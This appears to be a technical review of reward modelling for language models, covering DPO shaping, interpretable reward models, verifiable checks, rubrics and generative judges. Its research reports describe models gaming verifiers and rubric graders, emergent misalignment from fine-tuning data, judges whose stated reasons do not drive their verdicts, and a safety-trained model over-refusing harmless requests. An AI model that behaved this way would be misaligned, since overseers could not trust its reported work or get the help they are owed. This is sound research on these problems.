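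In the preference pair worked through earlier, the implicit rewards differed by 0.6 and the pair had a weight of about 0.35 in the gradient. Suppose the concept is heavy formatting, λ is 1, and the chosen response scores 1 higher on it. Adding this to the reward difference gives 1.6, and the weight falls to 0.17. Formatting already accounts for much of the choice, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. If the rejected response scores 1 higher instead, the total is −0.4 and the weight rises to 0.60. A negative λ has the opposite effect and encourages the concept.

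Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. It also kept much of the accuracy that DPO had added on other benchmarks. A stronger correction can teach more caution than the original labels contained, which filtering cannot do because it only stops the data from teaching compliance. A developer can therefore control a named concept in DPO training without building a separate reward model.

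The control is often imprecise. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually declined too. Sparse autoencoder features had narrower effects but reduced the target less. The team also tried to prevent four prompt-specific behaviours found in the audit, including flattering users who shared physics theories and inventing links to resources on sensitive topics. All four declined on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

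Another of the four was writing questionable fan fiction. DPO still increased it after the researchers filtered out the matching pairs. They found a much larger group of such examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, and suggest that other preference pairs amplified a habit the model already had. Checking the preference data alone would miss this cause.

### The same data can produce different models

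Many rules can fit the same labels, so the labels don't determine which one a model learns. Two studies found differences between reward models trained on the same data. Razin and colleagues found that explicit and implicit rewards differed on paraphrases, and Christian and colleagues found that Gemma and Llama reward models had different values. An audit of the labels would not have revealed these differences.

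Fine-tuning can also change behaviour far outside the subject of the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) follows up a study in which GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on deliberately insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. An auditor would probably notice the insecure code, but couldn't tell from it how far the effect would spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers have since produced the effect even with harmless or unrelated data.

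The model and the training process partly explain this. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can learn to confine the bad behaviour to the narrow domain, but only with an extra KL penalty. The general version reaches a lower loss and withstands disturbances better, so ordinary training tends to find it.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to data inspection, because training data that had passed an automated safety screen still made a small research model misaligned. The study was a deliberate stress test at Anthropic of a screen similar to those the company uses in production as one of several defences. It shows that passing such a screen doesn't guarantee a safe model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary data would cause the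 problem. Like the insecure-code study, it used fine-tuning data rather than preference pairs, so the risk for DPO is less certain.

Testing a separate reward model helps somewhat, because it has already generalised from the data. But the policy is another network and may generalise differently, so it still needs to be tested even if the dataset is clean and the reward model behaves well.

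## What does it cost to build a reward model with readable parts?

An ordinary reward model produces a single number, and investigators have to work out afterwards what it rewards. Some researchers instead calculate the number from named parts, such as honesty or verbosity. In the best-controlled comparison so far, this lowered accuracy by less than three points. The bigger drawbacks are the extra labels that some designs need and the work of checking whether the parts measure what their names suggest.

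### Parts that people name in advance

ArmoRM is an early design of this kind. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, started from an ordinary reward model with eight billion parameters and kept its network fixed. On top they trained a linear layer to predict 19 separate ratings, including helpfulness, honesty, verbosity and the readability of code. A small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and decides how much each rating counts:

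r(x,y) = g₁(x) × s₁(x,y) + … + g₁₉(x) × s₁₉(x,y)

Here s₁ to s₁₉ are the predicted ratings and g₁ to g₁₉ are the gate's weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The gate can put most of the weight on safety for a dangerous request and very little on it for a mathematics problem.

Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted λ times the verbosity rating from each of the others, choosing λ so that the corrected rating no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. The table shows invented ratings for two answers to the pumpkin question. In this example, the gate puts 70% of the weight on honesty and 30% on helpfulness, and λ is 0.5 for both.

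| Answer | Honesty | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Reward before correction | Reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Blunt | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.56 |

A developer could see from this table that the hedged answer originally won because of its honesty rating, and that its length accounted for the win. An ordinary reward model would have produced only the two totals.

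ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the benchmark by Lambert and colleagues, while the ordinary reward model it was built on scored 83.6. Most of the improvement came from reasoning and the harder chat comparisons, and accuracy on easy chat fell slightly. The improvement may have come from the training data rather than the readable parts, because ArmoRM also learned from about 585,000 rated examples, and ratings contain more information than preference pairs. Wang and colleagues point out that a pair rated 1 and 5 gets the same preference label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

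The extra computing was trivial. The team fitted the linear layer on an ordinary processor and trained the gate on one graphics card. The labels were the expensive part. One of the eight rated datasets took 200 human annotators, and GPT-4 rated another.

In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of labels needed. Their model scores a response on ten concepts, such as correctness, coherence and safety, then computes the reward from those scores using weights that depend on the prompt. This is called a bottleneck because the response is supposed to affect the reward only through the ten scores. For training, GPT-4o judged which of two responses was better on each concept.

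That makes ten labels for every pair, so the method requests only the most informative ones. To find them, it compares the predictions of several plausible versions of the model. If half of them are 90% sure that response A is more coherent and the other half are 90% sure that B is, a label would help resolve the disagreement, and its expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. If every version gives 50%, the gain is zero, because the versions agree. The model learned the concepts faster from labels chosen this way than from labels chosen at random, and its accuracy on preferences stayed about the same.

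The experiment doesn't show how the bottleneck affects the reward model's accuracy. Laguna and colleagues did not compare their model with an ordinary reward model, and they calculated the preference labels as a weighted sum of the ten concept labels. A model restricted to those concepts could therefore fit the preferences by design, but real annotators may care about qualities outside those ten.

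Developers can also add named signals to an opaque score instead of replacing it. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models four extra inputs: the response's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses, and its similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, this raised the AUC from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The score still depends partly on the network's activations, which are no easier to read than before.

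### Parts that an autoencoder finds

Sparse autoencoders supply parts without any concept labels. For a design called SARM, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained an autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. They used only the last token of each sentence, so that features would describe whole sentences rather than single words. They then discarded all the later layers, attached the encoder to the middle one, and trained the model on ordinary preference pairs to compute

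r(x,y) = w₁ × z₁ + w₂ × z₂ + …

where z₁ is the activity of the first feature and w₁ its learned weight. The version based on a three-billion-parameter model has about 49,000 features, at most 144 of which are active for any response. Every reward therefore splits exactly into at most 144 terms.

On RewardBench 2, a newer and harder benchmark, the version cut from an eight-billion-parameter model scored 73.6. An ordinary Skywork reward model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4, so the autoencoder's features helped. But they report no score for an ordinary reward model built on the same half of the network, so the results don't show how much the readable features lower the score, if at all. Training the autoencoder took about 40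 hours on a consumer graphics card, and training the reward model took another 40 on a much more powerful A100.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs even less training. It leaves the language model unchanged and uses autoencoders that others had already trained. From these it selects the 128 features that are active more often on chosen responses than on rejected ones by the widest margin, and the 128 with the strongest opposite pattern. Each feature has a direction in the model's activations. The method measures how far a response's activations point in each of the 256 directions and passes those numbers to a small scoring network. Only this network is trained, on about a thousand preference pairs, and it has less than 1% as many parameters as the usual approach trains.

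The researchers also tried other inputs to the scoring network. The table gives the accuracy in per cent with Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the layer's activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| The 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| The features' own activity | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

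Using the selected directions, which are more readable, instead of all the activations lowers the score by at most 0.3 points. When Liu and colleagues used each version to filter data for DPO, the selected directions led to slightly better policies.

The last two rows make it look less readable, though. Random directions do almost as well, so high accuracy is poor evidence that the selected directions mean anything. The features' own activity would be the easiest input to interpret, because most features are inactive for a given response, but it scores about two points lower than the selected directions. The scoring network also mixes its 256 inputs, so its output doesn't split into one term per feature as SARM's does.

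### Changing only the training objective

These designs change several things at once, which makes their price hard to measure. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, kept the architecture, the underlying network and the data the same and changed only the training objective. Their reward model is a mixture of experts. Each of K experts gives the response its own score, and a router reads the prompt and assigns each expert a weight π, with the weights adding up to 1:

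r(x,y) = π₁(x) × r₁(x,y) + … + π_K(x) × r_K(x,y)

This resembles ArmoRM, except that nobody tells the experts what to rate. Each expert is a linear layer on the frozen activations of an existing three-billion-parameter reward model, and the training data are plain preference pairs. The basic loss for a pair is

−log [π₁(x) × σ(Δ₁) + … + π_K(x) × σ(Δ_K)]

where Δ₁ is the first expert's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. Each expert therefore has to predict people's choices by itself, at least on prompts where it has some weight.

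This loss does not encourage the experts to specialise. When the researchers trained an ordinary mixture of five experts, the router weighted them almost equally for every prompt, and their outputs were similar, with an average correlation of 0.59. The researchers then added three standard penalties.

Sparsity = average of H(π(x)) / log K

H is the entropy of the weights, −Σ π log π. The penalty is 1 if all experts have equal weight and 0 if one expert has all the weight. If one of five experts has 96% of the weight and the others have 1% each, the penalty is 0.14.

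Balance = −H(average of π(x)) / log K

This term is lowest when the router gives each expert the same average weight over a batch of prompts. When the team left the term out, the router satisfied the sparsity penalty by sending every prompt to the same expert.

Diversity = average of corr(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)² over all pairs of experts

This penalises experts for agreeing about which responses are better. Without it, the router still divided up the prompts, but the experts' judgements had a correlation of 0.78, so the division made little difference. The complete objective is

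loss = basic loss + 0.5 × sparsity + 0.5 × balance + 2 × diversity

The first test used questions and answers from Reddit in four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models did not receive the category labels. Afterwards, the researchers labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts on which it had the most weight. Purity is the share of the expert's 50 top-weighted test prompts that belong to that category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy in that category minus the average accuracy of all the experts in the same category.

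| | Single reward model | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.71% | 72.88% | 70.18% |
| Correlation between experts | – | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Expert purity | – | 60.8% | 84.8% |
| Specialisation (points) | – | −0.4 | 5.6 |

The sparse mixture found all four categories. It even sent a question about electron shells and one about the history of philosophy to different experts, although both count as academic. Only the objective differed, so the penalties must have caused the change.

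A reward model with readable parts scores 2.7 points lower than the ordinary mixture, but only half a point lower than a single reward model. The second comparison seems more relevant to most developers, who would otherwise train a single reward model. The researchers repeated the test with 20 experts on general preference data, with a different underlying model, and on votes from LMArena.

| Training data and underlying model | Single reward model | Ordinary mixture | Sparse mixture |
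|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, Llama 3B | 70.7% | 72.9% | 70.2% |
| General preferences, Llama 3B | 83.5% | 84.8% | 83.8% |
| General preferences, Qwen 8B | 82.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| LMArena votes, Llama 3B | 64.6% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

The penalties lowered accuracy by 0 to 2.7 points. On the LMArena votes, using a mixture lowered accuracy more than making it sparse did. SARM did much worse when Wang and colleagues trained it on the general preference data, with an accuracy of 75.7%, and WIMHF's features reached only 60.4%. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SARM, because the experts started from an existing reward model's activations.

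### Why the sparse mixture loses accuracy

Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the router, which sometimes gives the most weight to the wrong expert. In one training run they examined in detail, the expert with the most weight on academic questions (36%) was right 65.8% of the time, while another expert, with 24% of the weight, was right 69.5% of the time. Professional questions showed a smaller mismatch of the same kind. Both categories are broad, which makes it hard for the router to match questions to the right expert. In cooking and fiction, the expert with the most weight was also the most accurate.

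These figures don't establish the explanation. The mixture was right on 70.5% of academic questions, so sending all of them to the better expert would have lowered its accuracy. The same is true of the professional questions. Better routing would have to choose the right expert for each question individually. The size of the loss in each category is also unclear. The researchers report losses of 7.1 points on academic questions and 4.4 on professional ones, relative to a single reward model, but these don't fit the overall loss of 0.9 points they report for the same run.

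Their experiments with different penalty strengths are better evidence. Accuracy was 71.5% when the experts were diverse but the router weighted them evenly, and 71.4% when the routing was sparse but the experts agreed with one another. It fell to 69.6% only when the routing was sparse and the experts were diverse. One possible explanation is that the router often picks the wrong expert, which matters only when the experts disagree. Another is that averaging five different judgements cancels out some of their errors. In either case, the experts' judgements contain useful information that the sparse router doesn't use.

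However, each of these results comes from a single run. In the same series, the mixture without any penalties scored 70.7%, two points below its average in the main comparison, so some of the measured drop in score may be due to chance.

### What 50 examples can change

Separate experts are also easier to recombine. Wang and colleagues froze the experts in mixtures trained on general preferences and retrained only the router on 50 examples of a new preference, such as favouring the funnier or the more scientifically rigorous answer. Averaged over seven such preferences, accuracy rose by 25.81 points to 72.1% for the sparse mixture and by 9.57 points to 53.5% for the ordinary one. The sparse mixture gained most on humour, going from 30% to 81%. It started far below chance because training on general preferences had led it to favour the more serious answer.

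This is the basis for the title's claim that interpretability is not just a tax. The sparse mixture was one point behind on the general preference data but nearly 19 points ahead after adaptation. The size of the advantage depends on the training data, though. When both mixtures were trained on LMArena votes, the sparse one gained 21.8 points and the ordinary one 16.4, finishing almost level at 79.2% and 78.7%.

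It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from readability. Retraining the router works well when the experts judge differently, whether or not anyone can describe the experts. SARM gained 15.3 points in the same test, more than the ordinary mixture, although the descriptions of its features matched their behaviour very poorly.

### Do the parts do what their names say?

ArmoRM's ratings are named after the labels that the linear layer learned to predict, but a rating can also measure something else. The correlation with verbosity shows that a rating called "honesty" partly measured length. ArmoRM also has two ratings for helpfulness, because two of its datasets came from different judges with different instructions. Nadaf tested six concepts, including helpfulness and verbosity, and found that none aligned closely with ArmoRM's reward. The cosine was at most 0.080, compared with 0.340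 in Skywork.

GPT-4o named SARM's features after reading texts that activated each one. Some names fit their examples loosely. One example for a feature called "ethical considerations" is the stock phrase inviting the user to ask further questions. The same sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang and colleagues also chose the feature most strongly associated with safety and changed its weight. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and other scores hardly changed. This is useful causal evidence about that feature, but not about the thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues warn that the autoencoder's features may not match the concepts people want.

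For the sparse mixture, the researchers had a language model describe the prompts that gave each expert the most weight, then checked the descriptions on new prompts, much as WIMHF does. The descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the router's weights. The average was 0.29 for the ordinary mixture and 0.09 for SARM's features. The sparse mixture's descriptions are informative but far from exact. Three of the 20 experts have nearly the same description, about harmful requests, and one expert's description correlates negatively with its weights.

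The team also tested the experts' roles using a mixture trained on 40 known attributes. They increased the weight of the expert most associated with an attribute and counted how many wrong choices became right. The sparse mixture beat the strongest baseline by 4.2 points on average. But increasing the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so much of the effect came from having distinct experts rather than from knowing each one's role. The experts' names were even less helpful for explaining personalisation. When the router adapted to a preference for innovative answers, the largest increase in weight went to an expert described as handling questions with factual errors or absurd premises.

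A more basic problem is that these descriptions cover only the prompts an expert receives. "Requests assistance with illegal, harmful, or sexually explicit activities" doesn't tell a developer whether the expert rewards refusing or complying. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, address this in a follow-up. They rank preference pairs by

contribution = π_k(x) × |r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected)|

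which is large only if an expert has a lot of weight and also sees a big difference between the responses. They apply the three penalties to these contributions instead of the router's weights, then have a language model describe the ten top pairs, including which response the expert favoured.

The new descriptions show which kinds of reply an expert prefers. One expert trained on Reddit data rewards "blunt, decisive guidance rather than hedged or meandering replies" to requests for advice, which would help someone investigating the pumpkin answer. Another, trained on general preferences, rewards generic textbook exposition over direct answers, which a developer might well consider a fault. The new descriptions also predicted the experts' behaviour on new examples better than the older ones did, with a correlation of 0.42 instead of 0.34 on Reddit. Accuracy fell by another 1.8 points on Reddit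 and 0.9 on the general data.

Deleting a faulty expert may not fix the reward model. Wang and colleagues removed each expert in turn and checked the pairs to which it had contributed most. The model's choice changed in only 7.2% of these pairs on Reddit and 1.3% on the general data, because the remaining experts usually favoured the same response.

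## Do rewards written as rules, rubrics or automatic checks solve the problem?

Some developers avoid an opaque reward model by writing the reward down. For mathematics and code, it can be a short program that checks the answer. For other tasks, it can be a list of criteria that a language model applies. People can read either much more easily than a network with billions of parameters. A program also takes less compute to run, so in that case the more readable reward is also the more efficient one. But models have learned to meet written criteria without doing what the developers wanted.

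### Automatic checks and GRPO

The simplest verifiable reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known correct one and 0 if it doesn't. Developers need problems with known answers or tests, but they don't need preference pairs or a reward model.

They often combine such rewards with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO does without PPO's value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

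advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes every token in a response with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in a response with a negative advantage less likely. As in PPO, training limits the size of each update and includes a KL penalty. Suppose the policy writes four responses to "What is 17 × 24?", and the check tests each one for 408.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
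|---|---|---|
| 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 425 − 17 = 408 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 350 + 58 = 408 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 330 + 68 = 398 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all four answers had been right, or all wrong, every advantage would be zero and only the KL penalty would contribute to the policy update from that prompt.

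The original version of GRPO still used a learned reward model. If an automatic check replaces it, only the policy and the reference model need to be in memory. Extra sampling partly offsets this saving, because GRPO usually needs many responses per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

The third response in the table gets full credit although 17 × 20 isn't 350 and 17 × 4 isn't 58. Reading the check reveals that the reward depends only on the final answer, but not whether the policy has learned to multiply or to write plausible working around a guess. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this kind of reward on tasks where a program could check both a decision and its explanation. A reward based only on the decision picked an unfaithful explanation over a faithful one 50.4% of the time, which is no better than chance.

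### A check with a loophole

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a check that models could pass without doing the task. Each puzzle describes some trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model must write a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The check applies the rule to the trains and compares the results with the labels, so a model can also pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

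To detect this, the researchers gave every train and car a new name and checked the same output again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. Out of 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 used such a shortcut in 4, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort in 83 and GPT-5 nano in 368. In some outputs, the list was disguised as a rule about particular cars. Older models such as GPT-4o, which the researchers believe were not trained with verifiable rewards, never used the shortcut.

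This comparison is only suggestive. OpenAI hasn't published how it trained these models, and two of the three Olmo 3 models, which did train with verifiable rewards, used no shortcuts either. The controlled experiment is much stronger evidence because it varied only the check. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, one with a check that used the original names and the other with a check that used new ones. With the original names, the model's reward began to exceed its score on the renamed puzzles after about 250 steps, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With new names, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment included only one run with each check, on one type of puzzle.

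The result also shows an advantage of readable rewards. Someone who suspects the right flaw can find the loophole by reading the check, and renaming the objects closes it. The repairs to learned reward models described earlier were far less complete. Developers can also look for loopholes before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does so by fuzzing, or feeding a check many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. One example of a loophole is a code check that accepts printed output as proof that a program works.

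Researchers disagree about how much imperfect checks matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work in which errors in up to 20% of checks left performance within one point of training with a clean check, and other work in which systematic errors made training stall or collapse. These findings may be compatible, because random errors reward no particular behaviour, whereas a policy can learn to repeat a mistake that is always rewarded. Another study suggests that the wrong programs a trained model writes are ones its base model already wrote, in which case training would make existing errors more common rather than create new ones.

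### Rules for refusing

No program can check whether a refusal is polite. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a team at OpenAI broke its policy on unsafe requests into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φ that each statement is true of a response. The reward is

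total reward = reward model's score + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

The team chose the weights w by generating good and bad responses to each prompt and fitting the weights so that the total reward ranked them correctly. This takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 responses, which the team used to improve the grader's instructions.

The alternative was for annotators to rank responses according to the same policy, which introduced unrequested preferences. In one experiment, some annotators favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless in other countries. The first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because the dataset contained too few examples of bad refusals. The table shows human evaluators' judgements of the final models, after the team fixed that dataset.

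| Training | No unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% |
| With written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance than the human labels, though only a little better than training without any safety data. They suit a policy that a company can state precisely. But much of the reward remains unreadable, because it still includes the old reward model's score and the grader is itself a neural network. Mu and colleagues found that their largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and their smallest only 44%.

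### A checklist for every prompt

Rubrics extend this idea by giving each prompt its own criteria. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model read a reference answer to a medical or scientific question and write a rubric of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is their share of the rubric's total weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion.

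A rubric for the pumpkin question could deal with hedging openly. The criteria and judgements here are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | Hedged answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the pumpkin would break apart | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains why | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Avoids needless hedging | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.65 | 0.73 |

With a weighted sum, anyone can see why the blunt answer wins, and changing a weight changes the result predictably. However, Gunjal and colleagues got their best results overall from a less readable version, in which the judge sees the whole rubric but gives a single score from 1 to 10. They describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

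On a set of medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, a policy trained with the single-score version got 35.9%. The score was 31.7% when the judge compared responses with a reference answer instead, and 23.9% when it had neither a rubric nor a reference. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the generated ones, at 34.8%. Rubrics therefore improved training, although the most readable way of using them wasn't the most effective.

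*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that developers also add rubrics to automatic checks. A rubric for mathematics can penalise bad reasoning steps that lead to a correct answer, such as those in the third response to 17 × 24.

### Satisfying the rubric, or only the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways rubric training can go wrong: the grader may credit criteria that a response doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit things that matter. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and counted how many a panel of three leading models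 unanimously judged unmet.

| Subject and grader | Rejected early in training | Rejected late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, cheap grader | 39% | 65% |
| Science, cheap grader | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 15–21% throughout | |
| Science, strong grader | 19–28% throughout | |

With the cheap grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The grader's typical mistakes were accepting half of a two-part criterion and giving credit for something the response only implied. A developer who saves money on the grader therefore gets a less trustworthy reward from the same rubric.

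A stronger grader didn't solve the second problem. The panel's models chose the trained policy's medical answers over the original model's on 86% of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78% of prompts when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training with the stronger grader raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

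The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should mention, but there are too many ways to be wrong or long-winded to list them all. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that deleting the criteria about pitfalls did not change their policy's score, perhaps because the generated ones were too vague. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this explanation is correlational. They also ran each configuration only once, and the panel consists of language models that may share the graders' biases.

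The policy's own probabilities gave a useful warning sign. The policy wrote responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the test measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrank as training improved the policy. With the cheap grader, it stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward, although readable, gave no sign that anything was wrong.

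Other researchers are trying to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to see when a policy begins to exploit them.

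### Judges that write before they score

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning about two responses before it chooses one. This gives people something to read for every decision, but it takes far longer than producing a score. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, trained one eight-billion-parameter model to judge with or without written reasoning. Its average score on three benchmarks was 77.6 when it answered with a single token and 84.2 when it reasoned first. A judgement took 0.12 seconds without reasoning and 27 seconds with it. At those speeds, a million comparisons made one after another would take about a day and a half without reasoning and about 10 months with it.

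More training data can replace much of the reasoning. An ordinary reward model of the same size scored 83.2 after training on 20 million annotations, compared with the 20,000 examples Wu and colleagues used. Their model can also be set to reason only when its quick answer is uncertain, which used 22.5% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, reasoning corrected the quick answer in 26% of cases but replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 18%. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that ordinary reward models mostly did better than generative ones on long responses. The exception was mathematical reasoning, where generative models exceeded 90% accuracy and most ordinary ones got about 70%.

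### Do the written reasons determine the verdict?

Developers usually reward these judges only for their verdicts during training. *Judging the Justification* (2026) points out that two judges with equally accurate verdicts can then get the same reward even if their explanations are completely different. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a team led by Alibaba's Qwen researchers compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points and counted how many appeared among the judge's five main reasons.

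The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right response about as often as the larger o3 but matched roughly half as many points. In one case, the user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. o3-mini correctly chose the response with "Under 100 Characters" in its heading but did not detect that the other response broke the limit.

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of matched points fell from 25% to 21%, and on creative writing from 24% to 17%. Reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% of the total. Rewarding the judge for matching the experts' reasons as well as their verdict raised the share of matched points to 37%, or 25% on creative writing. The average accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter judge also rose, from 76.8% to 82.9%, but this method required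 experts to write down their reasons.

Agreement with experts doesn't show that a judge model's stated reasons produced its verdict. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons. So a model can learn to write reasons that people agree with while something else determines its choice.

An experiment is needed to find out what determines the judge's choice. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) proposes keeping the texts the same and changing a cue that shouldn't matter. For example, an investigator could tell the judge that a famous company's model wrote the second response. If the verdict changes and the explanation mentions only the quality of the writing, the explanation has left out a cause. If the verdict stays the same, the investigator has ruled out that one cue, but others may still affect the verdict.

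## Does knowing the reward tell us what the final model learned?

The argument for keeping a reward model depends on the assumption that someone who understands the reward also understands the policy trained on it. This is true in the idealised case where training reaches the exact optimum, because the reward, the reference model and β then determine every probability the policy assigns. Real training falls short of that optimum, and the probabilities describe what the policy writes but not how the network produces it.

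### How a policy can differ from its reward

A policy may show only a small part of the behaviour that the reward favours. Suppose a reward model scores a hedged answer about the pumpkin 0.1 higher than a blunt one, β is 0.1, and the reference model hedges 1% of the time. The best policy multiplies the odds of hedging by e, so it hedges about 2.7% of the time. An investigator who examined only the reward model would correctly report that it favours hedging, but would be wrong to expect a model that usually hedges. Reinforcement learning also trains only on responses that the policy samples, so a high score for a response it never samples has no direct effect.

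The opposite problem is over-optimisation, where training optimises the policy for the measured reward so heavily that the true quality of its responses falls. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), one common explanation is that reinforcement learning keeps applying the reward model to responses unlike those it was trained on. A reward model can therefore look sound on every response an investigator tries and still give high scores to odd responses that only the trained policy writes.

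Even a flawless reward can leave the policy's goal undetermined. For example, one policy might hedge when it is unsure, another whenever a question is about physics, and a third whenever it expects a grader to approve. If every training prompt is a hard physics question and the grader approves of hedging on all of them, all three policies get the same reward. They behave differently only on other prompts, such as an easy physics question or a conversation that seems to have no grader. Studying the reward model can't show which of these policies training produced, because it gave them all the same scores.

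### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same gap in implicit reward. For each method they tried seven values of β, which sets the strength of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies with a weak KL constraint performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

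The shape of the decline resembles an earlier finding about RLHF. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, true quality in RLHF roughly follows

R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model's size and training data. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4, and the whole gain has disappeared by about 55. The same formula fitted the win rates of the DPO-type policies with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, though, so the match is weak evidence that the two declines have the same cause.

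The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, and larger ones were more resistant. IPO was the most resistant method, with little or no decline in the largest model. Summary length was part of the problem, since the implicit rewards of weaker models depended more on it. But correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

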